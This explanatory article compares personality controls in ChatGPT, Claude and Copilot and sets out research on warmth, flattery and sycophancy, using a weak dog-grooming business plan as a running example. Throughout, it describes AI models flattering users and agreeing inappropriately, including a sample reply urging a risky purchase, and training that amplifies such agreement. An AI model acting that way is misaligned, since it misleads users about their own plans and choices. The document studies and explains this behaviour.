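# User control over chatbot personality and warmth, and how people respond to insincere praise

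## What is an adjustable chatbot personality, and what counts as flattery?

A chatbot's personality is how it usually writes, such as how friendly or formal it sounds, how much it jokes, and how readily it praises or objects. Every assistant that runs on a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) has a default personality, which users get if they don't change any settings. Several consumer assistants also let users change it. Users can pick a personality preset, a ready-made style such as Friendly or Efficient, which ChatGPT lists under "base style and tone". Some assistants let users turn a single characteristic, such as warmth or emoji use, up or down. Users can also write custom instructions, which the assistant applies to every conversation. Anyone who wants to know whether a friendlier setting also brings emptier praise has to distinguish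 several things that people often treat as the same in everyday speech.

A user might show an assistant her business plan for a mobile dog-grooming service. She means to leave her job and spend her savings on a van. The plan is weak because it assumes twelve bookings a day from the first week and leaves out fuel and insurance. Here are four answers she might get.

| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
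| Warm and honest | "Leaving a steady job is a big step, and I'd love to help you get this right. Please don't buy the van yet. Twelve bookings a day from week one is very unlikely, and fuel and insurance are missing." |
| Warm and flattering | "What a brilliant plan! You have a real gift for business, and I'm so excited for you. Buy the van!" |
| Cool and honest | "Do not buy the van yet. Twelve bookings a day from week one is very unlikely. Fuel and insurance are missing." |
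| Cool and agreeable | "The plan is viable. The booking estimate is reasonable. Go ahead with the van." |

### Stance, demeanour and warmth

Stance is what the assistant says about the user's view or conduct, and demeanour is how it says it. The terms come from *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), which reports an experiment that varied the two separately. In the dog-grooming case, the two honest answers take the same stance with different demeanours. A reader who went by tone alone would wrongly group the warm honest answer with the flattering one, although the honest answer protects the woman's savings and the flattering one helps her lose them.

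Warmth is friendly, caring and encouraging language, whatever the content of the answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes usable instructions for rewriting an answer in a warmer style. The rewriter must use caring, personal language, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend, while leaving every fact and technical detail unchanged. This is roughly how to turn a cool honest answer into a warm honest one. The instruction to validate the user's feelings is more questionable, because feelings can rest on a mistake, and an assistant that validates them regardless has begun to take a stance.

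### Flattery and sycophancy

Flattery is praise that is excessive or undeserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turn this into a subtraction. They score how much praise an answer contains, estimate how much the situation warrants, and count only the surplus:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The amount of praise warranted rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability expected of the person. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but seems excessive for an engineer who has solved the same one. On this account, praise always involves evaluation, so "I understand why you feel that way" is not praise because it only acknowledges an emotion. Deciding when praise is excessive still takes judgement. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two teachers, each with more than thirty years in the classroom,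 to mark excessive praise, the teachers' agreement had a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flattering statement can be factually accurate and still be biased as an evaluation. The assistant could truthfully tell the dog groomer that her logo is charming and say nothing else. According to the paper, the main difference from human flattery is that a human flatterer wants something, whereas a model's flattery is a by-product of how developers trained it. This makes "insincere" an awkward word for a machine, so researchers mostly measure perceived authenticity instead, which is how far a user feels that the assistant's words are sincere and not just there to please.

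Sycophancy is the wider term, and means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The cool agreeable answer is sycophantic even though it contains no compliments. An assistant can also flatter without agreeing, for example by rejecting the plan but calling its author one of the sharpest entrepreneurs it has come across. Agreement and praise seem to be separate inside the models too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that they could increase or decrease each independently by altering a model's internal activity.

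Agreement alone does not make an answer sycophantic. If the woman's figures had been sound, "the plan is viable" would have been correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reserve the term for inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Sycophancy also does not require a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions, all of which unfounded praise can meet: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the answer moves towards it, and independent judgement suffers as a result.

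Researchers do not use the word "sycophancy" consistently. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Most experts therefore count open flattery as sycophancy, but not tone, which is a good reason to keep warmth out of the definition. The inconsistency also affects model rankings. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in a test of whether models abandon facts when a user disputes them, and as the least in a test of validation and framing in personal advice.

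Lay readers may distinguish warmth from flattery differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) had people rate chatbot conversations and found that perceived sycophancy has three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. The third, sounding enthusiastic, is close to what most people would call warmth. Some studies also combine warmth and flattery in their designs. Sun and Wang produced their "complimentary demeanour" by telling the model to keep a warm tone and praise the user, and their suggested phrases included "You're absolutely right!" An effect of that instruction could come from the warmth, the praise or the hint of agreement.

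### Where a default personality comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. To continue a novel or a forum argument well, the model has to reproduce how different sorts of people talk and reason. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, call these learned characters personas. Even before later training, the model can write passable lines for a helpful assistant in a dialogue with a user. Later training refines that character. Marks and colleagues find this picture useful but say they are unsure how complete it is. On their account, models start with a human-like manner, which developers then adjust. Anthropic's short public summary, *The persona selection model*, says that the company trains its assistant Claude to respond warmly and empathetically.

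Much of the refinement relies on raters, who compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers to predict which ones raters would choose. They then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a stronger tendency in the model. Suppose raters pick the agreeable answer over the honest one 60 per cent of the time for messages like the dog groomer's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning choices into scores, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's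 probability is then multiplied by e^(β × score) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where β is how strongly the training favours high scores. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often will give the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, 77 per cent at β = 3 and 88 per cent at β = 5. If raters prefer the honest answer, the same training makes the model more honest.

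Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour the agreeable answer. The rater may find it more supportive, or less embarrassing for the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and therefore mark the correction as wrong.

It is unclear how strongly human raters favour agreeable answers in practice. Of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7 per cent agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, analysed three large datasets of human preferences. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and only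 1.5 among annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreeable answers was often largest where the user was right. Where users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Ratings can therefore reward pleasing answers, but how much they do so depends a good deal on who is rating and what they are rating. Even a small preference may matter, because training can amplify it.

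Developers now also use AI models as raters, but this does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that an automated judge told to reward supportiveness or empathy may end up rewarding agreement.

The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions, usually written by the company, that the model receives before the user's message. It can be as simple as the line Sun and Wang used, "Consistently maintain a warm and encouraging tone throughout the conversation." A prompt is easy to change and doesn't alter the trained model. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* says that prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable". Training the traits into the model takes more work but gives a steadier character.

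### Trust, reliance and coming back

The flattering answer may affect whether the woman believes the assistant knows about business, whether she buys the van, whether she says she would ask it again, and whether she actually opens it next month. Researchers measure these four outcomes in different ways.

Trust is the belief that the assistant is competent or well-meaning. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, often with a 12-item scale first written for automated systems in general. Rehani and colleagues used three of its items, including "I can trust the responder". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a newer three-item short form for AI. Some researchers measure different kinds of trust separately. Sun and Wang measured belief in the agent's competence with pairs of adjectives such as unreliable and reliable, and emotional trust with statements about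 care and personal loss.

Reliance means acting on the assistant's output, so measuring it requires observing what people do. Usually, a participant makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design. Researchers can count how often people switch after seeing the advice, or how often their final decision matches it. To judge whether following the advice was wise, they also need to know which advice was correct. They can then separate over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). The first decision matters too, because someone who had already chosen the van before the assistant approved of it didn't rely on the assistant for that choice, even though they agree with it.

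Return intention is a user's stated willingness to use the assistant again. Rehani and colleagues had participants read someone else's conversation with a chatbot, B, then asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I would interact with B in the near future". Continued use is actual later use, which researchers measure from records of whether a person comes back, on how many days, and for how long. Measuring it takes weeks and access to those records, whereas asking about intentions takes seconds.

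A result about one of these outcomes may not apply to another. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may place high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, without checking its advice, and that others rely on systems they hardly trust because they have to. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, complained that AI was terrible at maths but used it anyway, and one explained that at two in the morning it was the only option. People also keep using systems because of habit, price or an employer's choice of software. A flattering assistant could therefore keep its users while losing some of their trust, or gain trust without affecting their decisions.

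Sun and Wang count the intention to keep using the agent as one dimension of trust, so a reader has to check which trust measure each of their results concerns.

### Effect sizes

Studies with different questionnaires produce scores on different scales. To compare them, researchers often convert the difference between two groups into Cohen's d, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

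The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary within the groups, so d = 0.5 means the group averages differ by half a standard deviation. In Sun and Wang's experiment, competence ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.42, so a half-point difference between two groups would give a d of about 0.35.

By Cohen's rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores are bell-shaped and one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score 56 per cent of the time when d is 0.2, 64 per cent when it is 0.5 and 71 per cent when it is 0.8, compared with 50 per cent when the groups do not differ. Even with a large effect, many individuals go against the trend. A d from a small sample can be far off the true value, and a d of 0.5 on a trust questionnaire does not measure how many people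 would buy the van.

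## Which personality settings do consumer assistants offer?

The dog groomer who wants a franker answer about her van has other options besides presets and custom instructions. Some products let her choose a whole character with its own face or voice. An assistant that remembers past conversations may also gradually adopt a manner that suits her, even if she never opens the settings. Companies disagree about which of these to offer. OpenAI has been adding menus to ChatGPT since August 2025, while Anthropic has announced the end of Claude's styles menu. Microsoft removed a tone menu from one version of Copilot and later gave the assistant faces.

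### ChatGPT's presets

ChatGPT's Personalization page has a drop-down list labelled "Base style and tone", with Default and six alternatives. The middle column below condenses the descriptions in OpenAI's help pages. The right-hand column quotes from OpenAI's sample replies to someone who wonders whether they are overthinking a message that was read an hour ago but not answered.

| Preset | Manner | From the sample reply |
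|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | "It's totally normal to start spiraling a bit" |
| Professional | Formal and precise, at ease with business jargon | "yes, you're probably overthinking it" |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty, reflects the user's thoughts back | "Probably. But that's not a moral failing" |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | "Probably, yeah—and that's not a criticism, it's human." |
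| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | "A single hour of someone not replying means roughly… nothing." |
| Efficient | Concise and plain | "You are assuming intent from silence." |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry, but practical | "people ghost their own laundry longer than that" |

All seven replies suggest that the person is reading too much into an hour's silence. In Sun and Wang's terms, the replies differ in demeanour but not in stance. Not every sample fits this description as neatly. On whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the Default reply opens with "Technically… maybe" and the Candid one with "not really", so someone who read only the first few words would get two different answers. Both replies then admire the animal's dexterity and turn to the obstacles. OpenAI chose these samples to show off the styles, so they are stronger evidence of what the company intends than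 of what users get.

The descriptions also cover more than tone. Friendly is supposed to bring out trade-offs and likely outcomes, and occasionally ask a clarifying question. Candid is supposed to point out risks and gaps. Efficient puts the answer before the reasoning, and Professional uses the workplace form of address in languages that have one. A user who picks Friendly for its warmth therefore also gets help thinking through decisions, and this menu doesn't let her choose one without the other.

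A preset stays on until the user changes it, and a change applies to every conversation, including existing ones. The help page gives instructions for the web and for phones and doesn't mention any restriction to paying subscribers. OpenAI says a preset doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules. A preset also isn't meant to affect everything ChatGPT produces. For example, if a user selects Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, ChatGPT should still produce ordinary code, without the chat. Saved memories and instructions can override a preset.

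### The four characteristics

In addition to its seven presets, ChatGPT has four adjustable characteristics, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists as warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to More, Default or Less, so there are 7 × 3⁴ = 567 possible combinations. Many of them must be hard to tell apart, since even the More setting for emojis is described as only "slightly more".

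Two of the four settings control the use of headers and lists, and of emoji. Setting headers and lists to "More" breaks answers up with headings, bullet points and tables, while "Less" produces paragraphs. Setting emoji to "Less" keeps an occasional emoji in chatty replies and removes them from informational ones.

Warmth and enthusiasm are closer to what people mean by personality. OpenAI describes More warmth as sounding "more sincere and kind", and More enthusiasm as showing excitement, curiosity and active interest. "Sincere" is an odd word here, because the setting changes the wording, and the user who turned it on knows that is why the assistant sounds kinder. For both characteristics, OpenAI says that answers will stay as long and as complete if the user chooses Less, but it gives no such assurance for More.

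OpenAI's help page shows how ChatGPT might answer a request for job interview tips at each setting. The warm and cool versions are both 26 words long. The warm one uses its first ten words for encouragement ("You've got this" and a remark that a little preparation goes a long way), then recommends strong stories, practising aloud and curiosity about the team. The cool one recommends researching the company, practising answers, using relevant examples, asking about the role and checking the logistics. When length is fixed, reassurance takes up space that advice could have used, but these are two invented answers, and a real warm answer could run longer.

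A characteristic applies to the current chat and to new ones. It combines with the user's chosen preset, so someone can have Candid with extra warmth or Quirky with no emojis.

### How the menu grew

OpenAI introduced presets on 7 August 2025, the day it began to release its GPT-5 model. There were four besides Default, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as distinct characters:

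- Cynic was sarcastic and dry.
- Robot was precise and emotionless.
- Listener was warm and laid-back.
- Nerd was playful and curious.

None of these personalities applied to spoken conversations. At first, changing the personality affected only new chats, so a user who disliked the tone of a long conversation had to start a new one. OpenAI removed that limit on 7 November 2025.

Five days later the company released GPT-5.1 with a longer list: Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky, with Cynical and Nerdy still available. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* counts five additions, whereas Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) counts three. Engadget's count fits OpenAI's wording better. Listener reflected the user's thoughts back "with calm clarity and light wit", and the description of Friendly repeats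 that phrase. The description of Efficient keeps Robot's direct answers "without extra words" but drops the word "emotionless". So Professional, Candid and Quirky were new, and the rest were old styles under new names. Between August and November, the names also changed from nouns for characters, such as Listener and Nerd, to adjectives for how ChatGPT talks.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications when GPT-5.1 came out, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that ChatGPT offered a choice of styles because one style could no longer suit its more than 800 million users. Simo also warned that some people might become attached to the models.

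The November release notes mentioned experiments with finer controls over how concise, warm and easy to scan answers were, and how often emojis appeared. The four characteristics released on 19 December 2025 included warmth and emojis, a headers and lists control that covered scanning, and a new control for enthusiasm. None of them separately controls length, but a user who wants shorter answers can choose Efficient or ask for them in writing. Engadget linked the new options to complaints about ChatGPT's default tone.

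OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It has also changed the default. In January 2026 it made the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational, and in May it announced that a newer default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, would use fewer "gratuitous emojis". The More and Less settings are presumably relative to the current default, so a person who set emojis to Less in December 2025 and never changed the setting may get different results a year later.

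### Writing the instructions oneself

Custom instructions are the least restrictive setting, because users can write whatever they like. OpenAI suggests that users include their job, their preferred tone, the kinds of output they need, and rules for the chatbot, such as asking for clarification when a request is vague. In July 2026 the company raised the limit from 1,500 characters (about 250 English words) to 5,000 (about 800) for its Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans. The announcement did not include the Free plan or Go, the cheapest subscription.

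Temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, are the one place where ChatGPT's custom instructions do not apply by default. They ignore both custom instructions and memory unless the user turns on personalisation at the start, an option OpenAI added in August 2026. The groomer could use a temporary chat to present her business plan to an assistant that has no information about how much she wants the van.

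Claude is moving from a menu of preset styles towards written instructions as the main way to adjust its personality. Anthropic introduced the styles for all Claude.ai users in *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style*, an announcement that Notebookcheck dates to 26 November 2024. Besides the normal style, users could choose Formal, Concise or Explanatory. These options adjusted length, polish and depth of explanation, but none was a setting for warmth.

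Users could also create custom styles. According to an older version of Anthropic's help page, a user could upload a document or paste in text, and Claude would analyse the writing and generate a matching style. Users could instead describe the style in words. Imitating a sample is an unusual way to set a personality because the user doesn't have to know what makes the writing sound as it does. Someone who uploads her own letters also gets an assistant that writes like her.

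Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces the end of this menu. In Claude, a skill is a saved set of instructions that the user can call up when needed. Under the change, Formal, Concise and Explanatory disappear, and Learning, a later default style, becomes a skill that users can install. Custom styles also become skills, but users have to enable them and then type a command to apply one. In Anthropic's example, a style named "concise pirate" becomes `/concise-pirate-style`.

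Anthropic recommends that people who don't want to bother with skills describe the same tone and format in their account-wide instructions, which apply to every conversation. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*, an earlier guide that calls these instructions "profile preferences", also describes instructions for a single project, which is a group of related chats. A user can give Claude a role or guidelines that apply only to that project, so the groomer could ask for a severe accountant in her business project without affecting her other conversations. Free accounts can have up to five projects.

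The change makes Claude's settings more flexible for people who know what they want and can put it into words, but it also makes them harder to discover. Newcomers can learn that answers can be shorter by seeing "Concise" on a menu, but not by seeing an empty box.

### Copilot's vanished selector

Microsoft Copilot used to let users choose between three conversation styles: Precise, Balanced and Creative. According to ElevenForum's *Change Conversation Style for Copilot in Windows 11 and Windows 10*, Precise gave shorter answers that stuck closer to search results, Creative gave longer and more descriptive answers, and Balanced fell in between. To switch styles mid-conversation, users first had to open a new topic.

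In July 2024 the conversation style selector disappeared from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version. In *Conversation Styles Missing*, a customer asked on Microsoft's community forum where it had gone (BrittneyRobertson, 2024). A reply said that, according to Microsoft support, the company wanted to spare users the "cognitive overhead" of choosing and have Copilot pick the right model for each conversation. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the three labels controlled more than tone. A user who chose Creative for its livelier prose may also have been choosing a different model, which would make it hard to tell what caused any change in the answers.

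The support message and Simo's post both start from the fact that people want different things from an assistant. OpenAI let users choose what they want from a menu, while according to the support message, Copilot works it out for them.

### Faces, voices and whole characters

Some controls let the user choose the assistant's character. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are built around this choice, since people use them for the characters. TechBriefly's *Microsoft brings back Clippy energy with a modern AI named Mico* (2025) reports that companion apps were already attracting millions of users, and that xAI had turned its assistant Grok into a set of risqué companions. A user who picks a flirtatious companion also chooses a tone, a relationship and probably a good deal of simulated affection, with no separate control for each.

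In October 2025, Microsoft added a milder kind of character to Copilot called Mico, an animated figure that accompanies voice conversations. Mico reacts to what users say and changes colour, and Microsoft says its expressions show support. Users who find it distracting can choose not to use it, and tapping it repeatedly turns it into Clippy, the paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office (Windows Central, 2025). Unlike text settings, a sympathetic face can convey approval of a plan even when the words are neutral.

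Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes a feature that lets users pick one of 40 animated faces, deliberately drawn not to look like photographs, and a voice to go with it. Microsoft released the feature to a limited group in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. It presents the portraits as a change in Copilot's appearance, with the same intelligence and safety features. If that is right, picking a stern-looking portrait should not produce sterner advice.

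Voices are partly a setting and partly a character. ChatGPT has a separate menu for them, and the choice varies by region and account. In October 2026 OpenAI added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, along with an English one called Bubbie. That name, Yiddish for grandmother, suggests a personality, whereas most of the other voices added that month are there to suit a language. Since August 2025 paying users have also been able to tell ChatGPT's voice mode how to speak, including its speed and tone. Microsoft plans to offer selectable voice styles in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *Multiple Voice Styles in M365 Copilot voice chats* (2026) lists the feature as in development, with release due in December 2026.

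ChatGPT users can also build characters with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs and offer a way to move to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connections to other apps.

### Adaptation that nobody asked for

An assistant's manner can change without anyone choosing a setting, sometimes within a single conversation. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, it said the model had become better at adapting its tone to the context. Two people using the same preset may therefore get responses in different tones, depending on how they write.

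Memory can carry a user's style preferences from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that Claude's memory is by default on for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for organisations on Team and Enterprise. Since August 2026 it has covered both ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. SiliconANGLE gives the example of someone who mentions in a chat that she dislikes bullet points that begin with a "loud" verb. Claude takes this into account when it later builds a report for her manager. She did in a sense ask for that, but a passing remark about one piece of work became a standing preference.

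In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a more automatic version of ChatGPT's memory, which selects the most important details and keeps them up to date. It is meant to help ChatGPT understand a user's preferences, goals and current projects.

Both companies let users see what the assistant has stored. Claude lists its memories by topic, and users can edit or delete each one. It leaves out sensitive topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. ChatGPT goes further in one respect, because since May 2026 users have been able to open a list under an answer to see which memories, past chats and custom instructions helped shape it. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every influence. These tools suit factual memories better than habits of tone. A user can easily find and delete "Runs a dog-grooming business", but there may be no entry that reads "likes to hear that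 her ideas are good", even if her past chats have pushed the answers in that direction.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot compared

The table lists the controls described so far. "Menu" means a choice between fixed options, "text" means instructions in the user's own words, "character" means a face or voice, and "adaptation" means the assistant adjusts by itself.

| Product and control | Kind | What the user can set | Where it applies, and for whom |
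|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: base style and tone | Menu | One of seven presets | All chats, old and new; no plan limit stated |
| ChatGPT: characteristics | Menu | Warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emojis, at three levels each | Current and new chats; no plan limit stated |
| ChatGPT: custom instructions | Text | Anything, up to 5,000 characters on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education | All chats, but temporary ones only if the user opts in |
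| ChatGPT: voice | Character | One voice from a list | Spoken conversations; the list varies by region and account |
| ChatGPT: memory | Adaptation | Which memories to correct, delete or switch off | Across chats; newest version reached US Plus and Pro users first |
| Claude: account-wide instructions | Text | Anything | All conversations |
| Claude: project instructions | Text | A role, context or guidelines | Chats in one project; up to five projects on free accounts |
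| Claude: skills replacing styles | Text, called up by a command | A migrated custom style, or Learning | Conversations where the user activates the skill |
| Claude: memory | Adaptation | Which items to edit or delete; whether to include sensitive topics | Across chats and Cowork; on by default for Free, Pro and Max |
| Copilot: Real Talk (announced 2025) | Menu | One mode | Conversations in that mode |
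| Copilot: Mico | Character | Whether to have the animated figure | Voice conversations |
| Copilot: Portraits | Character | One of 40 faces, and a voice | Voice conversations; limited release in three countries |

ChatGPT offers the most detailed preset controls over tone. Claude lets users describe the tone they want in their own words, which allows finer distinctions than any menu, but users have to think of those distinctions themselves. Microsoft has focused more on how Copilot looks and sounds.

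### Can users turn down the praise?

None of ChatGPT's four adjustable characteristics directly controls agreement or praise. A user can choose fewer emojis, but there is no setting for compliments or for how readily ChatGPT contradicts her.

Warmth may affect praise indirectly. When OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer in August 2025, it said this meant small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start". It distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". But the two can overlap. "Great start" judges the user's work, so it counts as praise under Vennemeyer and colleagues' account, and it is excess praise whenever the start is mediocre. OpenAI's definition also leaves out sycophancy that doesn't involve compliments.

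The later description of the warmth setting mentions kindness and a friendly tone, and its sample answer encourages the job applicant without judging anything she has done, so it is unclear whether choosing More warmth brings more compliments or only gentler phrasing. The effect of the enthusiasm setting is similarly unclear. Rehani and colleagues found that excitement is part of what makes a chatbot seem sycophantic to people, so turning enthusiasm down could make ChatGPT seem more honest without changing its opinion of the van.

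Among ChatGPT's presets, Candid comes closest to such a control. OpenAI recommends it for "gut checks" on plans and drafts where sugarcoating would get in the way, and says it should name risks and gaps, so it is meant to affect what the assistant says as well as its tone. It is also supposed to be encouraging and keep rooting for the user. Judging by its description, Candid with warmth set to More is the closest match on the menu for the warm and honest answer that would have served the groomer best, but she would have to guess this because neither label mentions praise.

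Microsoft came closer to addressing the matter openly with Real Talk, a Copilot mode it announced in October 2025. TechBriefly contrasts the mode with assistants that can be sycophantic and reports that it was designed to feel "grounded". It was also meant to mirror the user's conversational style. These aims are compatible if the assistant copies how a person speaks but keeps its own view of what she says. They conflict if the model has trouble separating the two. An assistant that has picked up the groomer's excitement may be less likely to tell her that twelve bookings a day is unrealistic. Real Talk was also a single mode, so users could not choose how much disagreement they wanted.

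Written instructions are the most direct option. In ChatGPT or Claude, the groomer can write, "Tell me what is wrong with a plan before you say anything good about it, and don't compliment me." No preset or characteristic is that specific. But she has to suspect beforehand that she will be flattered, and the people most pleased by flattery may be the least likely to suspect it. If she instead uses the menu to set warmth and enthusiasm to Less, she may get the cool but agreeable answer from the earlier table and still buy the van.

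## How does a setting change what the model writes?

Suppose the dog groomer picks Candid, sets warmth to More and asks ChatGPT whether to buy the van. Her settings change the text the model reads before it answers, but not the trained model itself, which is the same one other users get. A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so a paragraph asking for bluntness changes which words are likely throughout the reply.

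### What the model reads before the question

Five other layers may already be in place when the groomer asks the question. The invented examples below run from general to specific because OpenAI's help pages don't give the exact order in which the model reads the layers.

1. OpenAI's own instructions, such as its safety rules
2. The text behind her preset, perhaps a paragraph asking for blunt but supportive feedback
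3. Her characteristics, perhaps a line asking for more warmth
4. Her custom instructions: "Tell me what is wrong with a plan first."
5. Her saved memories: "Runs a dog-grooming business."
6. Her message: "Should I buy the van?"

There is good evidence that presets and custom instructions reach the model as text. OpenAI has published part of the system prompt behind Nerdy, a preset it later withdrew. In *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, OpenAI tells developers who want a similar effect in their own software to use system messages. OpenAI doesn't explain how characteristics reach the model, but adding a line or two of text would be the simplest way.

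These layers can contradict each other. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, contains general rules for such conflicts. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, ranks OpenAI first, then the developers who build on its models, then users.

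What the groomer writes can override a preset, even though OpenAI wrote the preset and that order would rank it higher. OpenAI says that a saved memory asking for serious replies may override or weaken a preset, and that instructions typed during a conversation can "adjust or obscure" it. So a preset, unlike the safety rules, is a default that gives way when the user asks for something more specific.

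The result is harder to predict when a user's settings conflict. For example, a user might set warmth to More but write "don't comfort me" in their custom instructions. OpenAI says only that characteristics such as warmth work alongside the preset, the custom instructions and the memories. It doesn't say which takes priority, so the user would have to try the combination to find out.

Memories raise a further difficulty because people rarely write them as orders. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version explains how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Under this approach, a memory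 is evidence about the user. "Prefers serious replies", saved while the groomer was doing her accounts, is weak evidence about how she wants a birthday poem for her sister. The update also removed much of the Spec's detailed style guidance, which presumably leaves more of these decisions to the model's judgement.

Besides code, presets aren't supposed to affect emails, résumés or social media posts, and ChatGPT should base their style on the request and the context. The groomer can therefore keep Cynical on and still send her bank a polite letter. In OpenAI's coding samples, the preset mostly shows in the sentence that introduces the program. The Cynical introduction to a simple maze game includes a prediction that the player will eventually wonder why they didn't go outside, while the Efficient sample has no introduction. The programs may differ too. When the request is for a text adventure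 set in space, the Friendly response describes a game with a small parser for typed commands, and the Cynical response describes one without it.

### Do presets change only the tone?

OpenAI says that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates", but its own samples don't quite support this. The seven replies to "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" all lean the same way, though they don't all give the same answer.

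| Preset | Is the person overthinking it? | What does the silence mean? | Comfort and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No direct answer | No view, but people's theories about it are usually unhelpful | Worrying is normal; no advice |
| Professional | Yes, probably | No view | No comfort; offers to check the message itself |
| Friendly | Probably | The other person is busy, not ignoring them | It isn't a moral failing; put it aside |
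| Candid | Probably | Unknown, but not negative | It's human, and the silence means nothing about them; go and do something else |
| Quirky | Implied by a joke | Roughly nothing | Little comfort; no advice |
| Efficient | They are assuming intent | Nothing can be concluded | An hour is not unusual; no advice |
| Cynical | Implied by a joke | Busy, distracted or not in the mood | It doesn't reflect on their worth; no advice |

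The setting most affects how the model interprets the hour of silence. With Friendly, the model treats the hour as "life might've gotten busy" territory and rules out "they're ignoring you." With Efficient, it writes that the person can't conclude anything without more data. If the other person is in fact ignoring the message, the Friendly reply is wrong, while the Efficient one isn't. The amount of reassurance also varies. The Candid reply has 77 words, many of them comforting, and the Efficient reply has 21.

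Other samples differ even more in substance. When asked for quick advice before a big presentation, Efficient recommends choosing one core message and repeating it, which would change the talk, while Professional recommends a breathing exercise, which would only make the speaker calmer. However, all seven presets answer yes when asked whether ants farm fungi. The presets seem able to change the content most when a question has no settled answer, such as whether to buy a van. They may also affect factual accuracy, since models that researchers trained to be warmer made more mistakes.

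These samples are weak evidence on their own. OpenAI picked them, and some look like only the opening of a longer reply. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so one reply per preset isn't enough to distinguish the preset's effect from chance.

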